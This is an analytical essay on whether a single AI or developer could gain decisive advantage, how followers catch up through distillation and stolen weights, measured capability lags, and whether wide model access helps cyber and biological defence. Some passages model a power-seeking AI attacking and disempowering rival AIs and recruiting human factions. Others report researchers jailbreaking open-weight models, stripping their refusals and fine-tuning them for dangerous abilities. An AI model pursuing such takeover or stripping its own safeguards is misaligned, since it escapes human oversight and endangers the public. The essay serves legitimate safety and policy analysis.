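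Cortés and Pizarro came up in the discussion of Grace's summary because each arrived with a few hundred soldiers and defeated an empire of millions. Other readers objected that epidemics had weakened the empires and that large numbers of local rebels had joined the invaders. Kokotajlo thought the rebels strengthened the comparison, because an AI could also recruit human factions and play them off against one another. But the epidemics make it hard to infer from these conquests how large a technological lead a conqueror needs.

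In the same discussion, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world economically, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. By the same reasoning, a project that spends a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold increase, so the required increase shrinks as AI companies grow. These figures assume that productivity elsewhere stays constant. If everyone else becomes ten times as productive, each requirement is ten times as high.

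Even a very large lead gives dominance only if a single agent can act on it. Grace notes that copies of one AI could together outperform all of humanity while many different parties controlled them. Each party would then hold only part of the copies' combined power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the rapid self-improvement most likely to produce a huge lead also makes the developer more likely to lose control of its system. If that happened, the AI might have a decisive strategic advantage, but the company or state that built it would not.

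### Lag, attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein avoid the difficulty of measuring capability gaps by working entirely with lengths of time. They ask how likely it is that a single AI ends up in power, given that at least one AI exists with general intelligence, strategic awareness and a drive to seek power. They call this the *polarity problem*. Their simplest model has four parameters:

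- **Lag time** is the time between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- **Takeoff time** runs from an AI's creation until it is acting freely and can plan and carry out an attack or defence.
- **Attack time** is how long an AI then needs to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disempowers an undefended rival.
- **Defence time** is how long it needs to protect itself against such an attack.

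The first AI can complete its attack after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The second can protect itself after the lag plus its own takeoff and defence times. Both sums include the takeoff time, which cancels out, so in this model the length of the takeoff makes no difference, contrary to Bostrom's rule. A single power results if the attack time is shorter than the lag plus the defence time. With a lag of four months and a defence time of one month, the first AI wins if it can complete its attack in under five months.

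If defence takes longer than attack, the first AI wins even when its rival is only a moment behind. If the lag is longer than the attack time, the first AI wins however quick the defence is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally consider both conditions fairly likely. In one illustration, they suppose that lags last months while attacks and defences take days, and the probabilities they assign give at least a 92% chance of a single power. In another, the lag averages 15 units of time, the attack 30 and the defence 3, and the chance is about 0.3%. The model shows which times to estimate, but nobody has measured them for AI systems of this kind, and plausible guesses lead to opposite conclusions.

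The takeoff time cancels out only because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that every AI takes equally long to complete its takeoff and that an attack's success doesn't depend on the two sides' relative capability. They accept that the shape of the takeoff would matter if the second assumption were false. Speed can also matter because more advanced AI needs less time to attack and to defend. Suppose an attack takes ten months, a defence takes four, and the lag is four. The rival is ready after eight months and survives. If faster progress halves the attack and defence times but not the lag, the attack takes five months and the rival needs six, so only one power remains. If the lag halves too, the rival needs only four months and survives again. Bostrom's rule therefore holds under the same condition as before, that the lag does not shrink when everything else speeds up.

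An AI that could win might still choose not to attack. In a later version of the model, each AI compares the expected value of its options, and if a failed attack would do it little harm, even a small chance of victory is enough reason to attack. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, because its worst outcome is being attacked while undefended. Having more rivals also favors defense, since each is another possible attacker and another opponent to defeat.

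With five developers, the nearest rival limits the leader most. Suppose that each has one AI, that the lags are again 0, 2, 4, 7 and 12 months, and that a defence takes one month. The leader has thirteen months to complete an attack on the last developer's AI but only three to complete one on the second developer's. To become the sole power it has to defeat all four, so it fails if it hasn't defeated the second developer's AI within three months. If the second developer dropped out, the leader would have five months to defeat its nearest rival.

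## Why followers catch up or fall behind

A leader can pull away from its rivals only if its improvements reach them slowly. In their 2008 debate, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how easily improvements would spread, as well as about the speed of takeoff. Yudkowsky expected one project to find the crucial ideas and its AI to use them to improve itself. He thought the gains would mostly stay inside that project, because AIs with different designs could not easily use its improvements. Hanson expected AI to require many separate improvements, more than any one team could find. He thought projects would buy, sell and copy them, and that a project that kept to itself would miss everyone else's discoveries and fall behind.

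The history of language models mostly supports Hanson on copying. Nearly all leading developers build on the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and one company's model can learn from another's answers even if their designs differ. But the leading companies now publish much less about their methods, and the research feedback Yudkowsky expected has begun, at least at Anthropic.

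### How followers catch up

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with far less computing power than their American rivals. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

A follower spends much less on research because the leader has already shown what works. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had nearly reproduced it, although little about it was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months, some with several times less training compute.

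Researchers also take unpublished methods with them when they change jobs. This probably helps American companies more than Chinese ones at present. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at US institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much, and their shortage of chips leaves researchers less free to try new ideas.

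Copying a new method takes at least as long as training a model with it, even if the follower understands the method on the day of its release. In Epoch AI's example, training takes about three months. If a faster takeoff doubles the leader's pace but a training run still takes three months, the follower's lag can't shrink in proportion, so the capability gap grows.

As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, more developers can afford to train a model of any given ability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) calls this the access effect. It also describes a performance effect, in which the same savings let the largest investors train better models than before. An ability can therefore spread to many developers while the richest ones stay just as far ahead.

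Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower. Both triple their compute every year, and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as effective each year, so effective compute grows ninefold a year. If nothing else helped the follower, it would stay nearly 13 months behind. Most measured lags are between four and seven months, which at this growth rate corresponds to a two- to fourfold gap in effective compute. If these invented growth rates are about right, followers must be making up a factor of three to five by other means.

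One way followers catch up is *distillation*, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends a rival's model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family that were trained on R1's outputs. On a set of mathematics problems, R1 scored 97%, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 94%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 84%. On difficult science questions, the scores fell much faster, from 72% to 62% to 34%. Distillation transfers some abilities cheaply, but a small model loses much of the original's breadth.

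Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably less than tenfold. A follower must also do its own reinforcement learning, because a model learns to work through long tasks largely by trial and error. But distillation requires little data. About 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from conversations with Anthropic's Claude.

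Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of training on Claude's outputs, a practice known as distillation. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Outsiders know little about how much it contributes. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) tried to date when large-scale distillation might have begun. He found that Chinese scores on one popular index had risen faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, despite the American companies' advantages in compute, data and staff. But he also gave other explanations for the faster rise, including that catching up is easier than going first and that he had picked the two fastest-improving Chinese laboratories.

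The next few releases from Chinese laboratories may give better evidence of how much their progress depends on distillation. In October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and American companies increasingly hide their models' chains of thought, which are especially useful to copy. If distillation accounts for much of the Chinese laboratories' progress, their lags should lengthen, though a simultaneous shortage of chips will make the cause harder to identify. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that leading companies sell distillation rights to American developers of open-weight models, which would turn a disputed practice into something like the trade that Hanson predicted.

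A rival that steals a model's weights immediately has the same model as the leader without having to train it, although it doesn't have the leader's training methods or the chips to run as many copies. Unless the rival can improve the stolen model or use it to speed up its own research, it will be six months behind again after six months.

Open release lets anyone with enough chips legally run a model that is no further behind the frontier than the best open one, and other developers can study that model and build on it. Open models have also become much more useful. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), nobody used R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 from Z.ai and Kimi K3 from Moonshot can do many of the coding jobs from which Anthropic earns its money. But the developers of these models may stop publishing them. Epoch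 AI notes that Meta and Alibaba have moved towards closed releases, while Baidu has moved the other way. If Moonshot and Z.ai also closed their best models, everyone who depends on them would fall behind, even if no laboratory slowed down.

### How leaders stay ahead

Compute helps a leader innovate as well as train its final models. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, so a company with more compute can test more ideas at larger scale. Some innovations, including the Transformer, also bring larger gains in larger training runs. The ideas that followers copy came mostly from companies with plenty of compute, such as Google and OpenAI, which developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. DeepSeek has found notable ways to economise, but Epoch AI sees no reason to expect companies with less compute to innovate faster overall.

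Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States has 75% of the world's computing capacity. Chinese companies have avoided American export controls partly by renting Nvidia chips in other Asian countries. In late 2026 the US government tightened its rules on such rentals, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed its releases as a result. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's next chip offers 2 petaflops for the low-precision arithmetic used to run models, compared with 50 for Nvidia's Rubin. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which makes less efficient chips more practical, but Qian argues that electricity cannot replace the advanced chips and memory China lacks.

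Training data is also becoming harder to copy. Laboratories do their initial training on much the same internet text, but later training increasingly uses specialised tasks that companies make or buy. According to an estimate Qian cites, later training grew from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 55% in late 2026, while initial training shrank from 67% to 7%. China's specialised data industry is at an early stage, and Chinese laboratories still buy some of the specialised data they use.

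A leader can also keep its strongest model to itself for a while. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company launched it on 7 April through a restricted programme, and released the related Fable 5 more widely in June. For more than three months, Anthropic's researchers could use Mythos Preview in their work, while competitors could not train on the model's outputs through ordinary paid access. Anthropic also kept its methods secret, removing details of its speedup from METR's report.

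Research feedback is the advantage that could grow most. If the best models speed up AI research the most, a company that gets them first and has more chips to run them on will improve faster even if the compute gap stays the same. Followers get some of this benefit too, because they can rent a rival's released model or use their own. On KernelBench, which tests whether AI can write code that uses AI chips efficiently, scaling01 found that Kimi K3 matched Fable 5. Such code reduces the chip time each experiment needs, which especially helps laboratories short of chips.

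### The measured lags

All the main measurements of a follower's lag give the time since the leaders first reached the follower's present level. How long the follower will take to reach the leaders' present level can't be measured yet, and it may be much longer if the leaders have sped up since they passed the follower's level.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier in October 2025. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, counting from the last date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better than the open model. They also found an average gap of 8 points, which suggests a longer lag. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a rise of 8 points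 takes nearly seven months.

Their significance test probably explains part of the difference. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, but its true score could be anywhere from about 148 to 159. That range includes the 153.5 that Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier, so a test of this kind can treat the two as equal. Wide margins of error therefore make a follower look closer in time, and the four-month lag is nearer the low end of what the scores support.

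The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) focuses on cyberattacks, where a lag is especially important because it gives defenders time to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Open models seem to do relatively worse on long attacks, although AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

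Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer cyber estimate, for GLM-5.3. It also lists a similar lag, about seven months, for open models on a very different task, answering questions about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

The engineer Sebastian Raschka compares open models with closed ones on the first version of an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. He keeps the version fixed so that changes in the tests don't distort the comparison. For each open model, he finds an earlier closed model with at least the same score and counts the days between their releases. His results up to 3 December 2026 appear in Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*

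| Source | Test | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Best open-weight models | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Best open-weight models | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, from 2023 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index, preliminary | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
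| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber tasks | Leading open-weight models | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Head Topics, on Raschka's figures | Fixed Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |

How far behind a follower appears depends more on which test is used than on which laboratory is tested. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But none of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement covered cyberattacks, biology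 or advanced mathematics, as scaling01 points out. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested Kimi K3 on cyberattacks and found it well behind the leading American models, though ahead of GLM-5.2, The Decoder reports.

Estimates for Kimi K3.1 Pro disagree in the same way. Raschka's figure of 64 days would make it nearly level with Claude Fable 5.1. But in late November it scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's current main index, while Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 scored 65. Chinese models lost ground when Artificial Analysis added tests such as one for made-up answers. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives a gap of only 11 to 12 points on the same index, which still leaves Kimi behind. The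 blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in November that nobody had yet released an open model in the same class as Fable.

A follower's lag also grows between its releases. By 3 December, Fable 5.1 had been out for 93 days and Moonshot had released nothing better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Moonshot's lag had grown by a month since that model's release. Raschka's lags, which are mostly between two and six months, are measured when a follower releases a model, which is when its lag is shortest.

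The leaders are much closer together. Epoch AI counted 17 changes in the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. In late November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and trailed it by three points on Artificial Analysis's index. Google's Gemini 4 Neon was one point behind Astra.

### Unreleased models and unequal compute

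These measurements compare only publicly available models, but the leader's best model may be unreleased, like the three that METR assessed at Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that METR also identified an unreleased model from 2022, so withholding models is not new.

A follower's true lag differs from the lag between released models by the difference in how long each side waits before release. Suppose a leader uses each model privately for four months before release, and a follower releases its models after one month. If the follower's released models are five months behind, its newest internal model is eight months behind the leader's. American companies probably wait longer than Chinese ones, partly because they test for safety more thoroughly, and scaling01 thinks this extra testing could add a month to the true lag. But he had no access to Chinese laboratories' internal models, so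 nobody can yet calculate the correction. Anthropic's internal models also aren't proof that it is ahead of OpenAI, which has unreleased models too.

Public scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a developer has the chips to run. A developer can partly make up for a shortage of chips with models that need less computing power. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. Prices also reflect profits and discounts, so they are only a rough guide to how many copies fit on a chip.

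### Is the gap in research ability widening?

Scott Alexander now thinks that leads are fairly stable. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he puts the closed frontier about six months ahead of the best open model and says the gap has been that size for several years and will probably stay that way. The table is roughly consistent with this view. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, the general lag grew by a month while the cyber lag shrank, though differences in method could explain either change. Tom's Hardware projects that the Chinese lag could reach nine months, but gives no calculation.

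If the leaders speed up, the capability gap grows even when followers stay the same number of months behind. In July, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 16 for Z.ai and about 14 each for OpenAI and Moonshot. Extrapolating the overall trend for Chinese models, he expected one to match Mythos Preview 11 months after its launch. That is about twice the lag he measured for Kimi K3 by looking back to when a leading model first reached the same score.

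However, Anthropic's figure depends heavily on Mythos Preview, without which the rate falls to 18 points a year. In the spring, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might simply have caught up after trailing on the index, or have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not repeat. METR later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration over the year, but the company may still have been catching up. That would help explain why OpenAI was level with Anthropic on the index in November. Any lead that Anthropic's research had gained over OpenAI's had not yet appeared in their public models.

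The case for a widening gap is stronger for laboratories with little compute. They have fewer chips for experiments and for running AI researchers, and new restrictions have made chips harder to get and distillation harder to do. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap with American AI may be "actually widening". But the claim that these laboratories are falling behind in research ability still rests on their disadvantages in compute, not on measurements of their research. METR has examined only Anthropic. To test the claim, someone would need similar access to OpenAI, Google and at least one Chinese laboratory to compare how much progress each makes with the same amount of compute.

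### How many developers are comparable

The number depends on which ability has to be comparable and how large a lag is acceptable.

| Measure in late 2026 | Comparable developers |
|---|---|
| Overall scores of released models, within four points on Artificial Analysis's index | Three: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google |
| Overall ability within about six months of the leader | At least five, adding Meta and Moonshot |
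| Cyber ability | At least two, Anthropic and OpenAI. The best open-weight model is six to seven months behind |
| Compute | A handful of American companies |
| AI research, including unreleased models | Unknown, because only Anthropic has allowed a detailed outside assessment |

The count of five is the least certain of those given. Meta belongs on the list because its models scored between Moonshot's and Anthropic's in November. Moonshot belongs on it if Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as close as Kimi K3 was. Raschka's index supports this, but Artificial Analysis's current index makes it doubtful. Without the Chinese laboratories, there would still be several close competitors, but all would be subject to the same government.

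How long these developers stay comparable depends on how fast AI improves. If capability grows 10,000-fold over three years and lags stay the same, a developer seven weeks behind will have about two-thirds of the leader's capability, and one six months behind will have about a fifth. If the same growth takes one year, those shares fall to a bit less than a third and a hundredth. In the faster case, the leading American companies would still be rivals to some extent, but Moonshot would not.

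## Sharing AI widely in a gradual takeoff

Suppose AI improves over several years and enough developers keep pace that none can override the others. Giving AI to everyone, as OpenAI's founders proposed, then makes people safer only if the well-meaning majority can use it to prevent or limit the harm others do, and starts doing so before attacks come. If anyone can download and retrain a model, this access must also not help attackers much more than it helps defenders.

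### How much a well-meaning majority helps

Few people want to cause mass harm, so the founders were almost certainly right about most people's intentions. But a tiny share of a large number of users can still be a lot of people. Suppose ten million people have a model that could help with a catastrophic attack, one in 100,000 of them wants to carry one out, and each of those 100 people has a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds within the year is then 63%. If only a thousand of the ten million, picked at random, had the model, the chance would be about one in 10,000.

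The well-meaning majority reduces this danger only if its use of AI lowers each attacker's 1% chance of success. To cut the yearly risk from 63% to 5%, it would have to make each attacker about twenty times less likely to succeed. In his comparison with humanity's collective force, Altman doesn't explain how the majority would do this.

Society can limit the harm from ordinary crime in several ways. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* distinguishes between avoiding the harmful use of an AI system, defending against the initial harm and remedying what follows. It applies this distinction to AI that writes convincing scam emails. A mail filter can stop most of the emails, and a bank can refund customers who fall for the rest. Society can tolerate many failures of this kind, but it can't remedy a pandemic afterwards, so defences against one have to work nearly every time.

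### Cyber security

People who attack software and people who defend it both search programs for flaws and check which ones someone could use to break in. The attacker then writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw, while the defender writes a patch that removes it. AI that finds flaws well therefore helps both sides. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted defenders with early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

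Defenders also have an advantage over attackers because they can search a program for flaws before releasing it, and one patch protects everybody who installs it. In *Plural AI*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) argues for wide access to many different models, which he calls plural AI. He expects defence to have the upper hand in software in the long term, though he thinks intrusions will get worse first.

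How well this works depends on whether the defender's model is as good as the attacker's. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws that current AI could find. The defender's model finds 90 of them, and the attacker's model, which is equally good but unrelated, finds 90% of the remaining ten, giving the attacker nine flaws to use. If the defender had an older model that found only 60, the attacker would have 36. If both sides used the same model, they would tend to miss the same flaws, and the attacker might find hardly any. An attacker may need only one flaw, so falling slightly behind is dangerous for a defender. This is a good argument for giving the best available model to as many defenders as possible.

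But finding a flaw does not fix it, and a patch protects only the people who install it. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected attackers to concentrate over the following months on known flaws that many organisations had not yet patched. A published patch can even help attackers find the flaw it fixes.

Anthropic's researchers tested how quickly a small version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could use public information about two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Google's Chrome browser. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model combined the flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, which took 20 minutes of a person's attention and cost $20.40. At that speed, a company that needs a month to install a patch is exposed for nearly the whole month. Browsers mostly update themselves,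 but hospitals and water companies often run equipment that someone has to update by hand or that can't be updated at all.

The founders' argument is therefore stronger for writing patches than for installing them. AI may also help with installation, for example by testing whether a patch breaks other software. But an organisation with no security staff gains little from an available model if nobody there downloads it.

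Attackers have also been slow to adopt AI. After Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, criminals could run a capable model themselves instead of buying stolen access to commercial ones. Yet a security researcher said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that much of the AI-made malware in circulation was poor, and that attackers lacked the skill to use AI on the scale they wanted. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) adds that researchers could already find many of the flaws Mythos finds without using it. If attackers could also find them, restricting Mythos kept less from them than the number of flaws it finds suggests. However, better models also reduce the skill an attacker needs, so attackers' current lack of skill offers only temporary protection.

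### Biology

Protecting people against a new virus is slower than patching software. Even if AI designed a vaccine in a day, someone would have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of people. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, suggests other physical defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, building systems that detect outbreaks early and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She offers these as a sketch, not as expert advice. They all depend far more on money and organisation than on extra copies of a language model, so giving AI to millions of well-meaning people would not by itself put them in place.

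An attacker also has to work with physical materials, and this may currently protect people better than any AI defence does. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use only the ordinary internet. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

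The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so, and the difference was not significant. Participants with AI did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), though chance could explain that gap too. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

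Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to show how to hold a pipette in a video than to explain it in text. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that a beginner has no way of noticing.

These results are weaker evidence of safety than the main figures suggest. Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial would have detected a doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time. The models are also more than a year old, and the trial did not include trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the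 worst case. However, the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did each task separately, so a real attacker would face obstacles that they did not.

The difficulty of laboratory work gives society some time to build its defences, but it doesn't support the case for wide access, because it would exist even if nobody had AI. It could also disappear without warning, for instance if automated laboratories that run experiments to order became common and did not check what their customers wanted. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that nobody can detect someone using a model to develop such weapons if the model runs on that person's own hardware.

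### Models that anyone can modify

A developer that keeps the weights can screen requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people tried to use Claude for purposes including cyberattacks, scams and biological misuse. Naam says that many current attacks come from people who trick a closed commercial model into helping them. Closed models may be prominent in the known cases partly because developers such as Anthropic can see how people use them, while nobody keeps comparable records for models that run on attackers' own machines.

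Being watched also discourages some attackers. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that attackers who used a leading model risked exposing their methods and targets to its developer. He thinks this helped limit their use of AI agents until GLM-5.2 gave them a capable alternative they could run in private.

Developers of open-weight models train them to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can undo that training. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude. Kumari adds that the team also altered the weights so that the model refused less often but could still do most of its normal work. Z.ai had given GLM-5.3 several layers of protection. According to the Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen, these included systems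 that screen requests and monitor the model's work. Such systems protect the copies on Z.ai's servers, but someone who runs the model elsewhere can leave them out.

Anthropic sells a competing product and benefits if people distrust open models, so its findings need independent support, and they have some. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, had already found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed the model to help develop exploits. AISI writes that people with a model's weights can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse requests.

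Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it any new ability, but an attacker could try to add some by training it further on dangerous subjects. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how far someone could take this. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but not enough to build such a model from scratch. The researchers trained gpt-oss to stop refusing and then to do as well as possible in biology and cyber security.

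The modified model answered written questions about biology very well but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Overall it performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI was already selling and did not consider highly dangerous in either field. In biology it was slightly better than other open models on some tests and about equal on the rest. Wallace and colleagues had not given those models the same extra training, so this small advantage may be exaggerated. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its safety advisers accepted the result, and OpenAI published the weights.

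This is a better way to assess an open model than testing only the version its developer releases. But the result concerns one model, which OpenAI had already trained extensively, and further training can improve other models much more. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. On one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 did so in none. GLM-5.2's weights had been public for about two months, so a well-equipped attacker could have attempted the same improvement in secret, though few have Z.ai's skill and data.

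OpenAI's comparison with existing open models can also miss danger that builds up over many releases. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little. But after ten such releases, attackers may have far more dangerous models than before. The comparison is still fair to a single developer deciding whether to release a model, since withholding it achieves little if an equally good one is already available. But a government or an industry setting a rule for all developers has to consider the combined effect of all the releases.

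### A head start for defenders

Keeping a dangerous ability from attackers forever would be very hard, because matching any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper. Toner points out that a task that once needed one of the world's largest computing clusters may run on a good home computer a couple of years later. To stop people reaching that level, governments would have to monitor more people and machines every year, with less and less effect. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* similarly criticises such a policy because it fails completely if its single point of control fails, whereas many separate defences would not all fail at once.

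Toner proposes using the delay before an ability spreads, which she calls an *adaptation buffer*. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and researchers can lengthen it by predicting dangerous abilities earlier.

Anthropic put this idea into practice in April 2026 by launching Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a restricted programme that let selected organisations look for flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable tool. In early June Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had the strong safeguards needed for a general release. The following week, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Upgrade for Cyber Partners and a ‘Safe’ Version* (2026) repeated that statement and reported that the public would now get its own version. OpenAI has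 released GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to widen access and relax these restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

Defenders have exclusive use of a model at most until another developer publishes an equivalent, and they have less time if the leader waits before giving them access. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks when Glasswing began. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August, six months after those staff first had Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, a test that uses flaws in Chrome, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. Glasswing's partners therefore had a head start of a little under five months. Even if Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview for two years, attackers could still have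 begun using GLM-5.3 that August.

So the length of the head start depends on the least patient developer among those who have caught up. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners and held back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay. But *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that publish the weights of capable systems. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had also overtaken GLM-5.2 in cyber ability, so Z.ai alone could not have delayed the spread of such abilities for long.

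Toner's buffer can be longer than the follower's lag because some preparation doesn't require the new model. She thought it was already clear in 2025 that AI would be able to help beginners make known pathogens, so governments could have begun stockpiling protective equipment then. Cyber defenders can also replace old equipment and practise recovering from an attack before anyone builds the new model. But they can't use it to search their own code for flaws until it exists.

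In July 2026, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in cyber abilities. That is long enough for a large software company to find and fix many flaws, but too short to replace a power grid's control systems or build a vaccine industry. A head start therefore helps most in software security, where AI does much of the defensive work, and very little in biology unless the slow work began years earlier.

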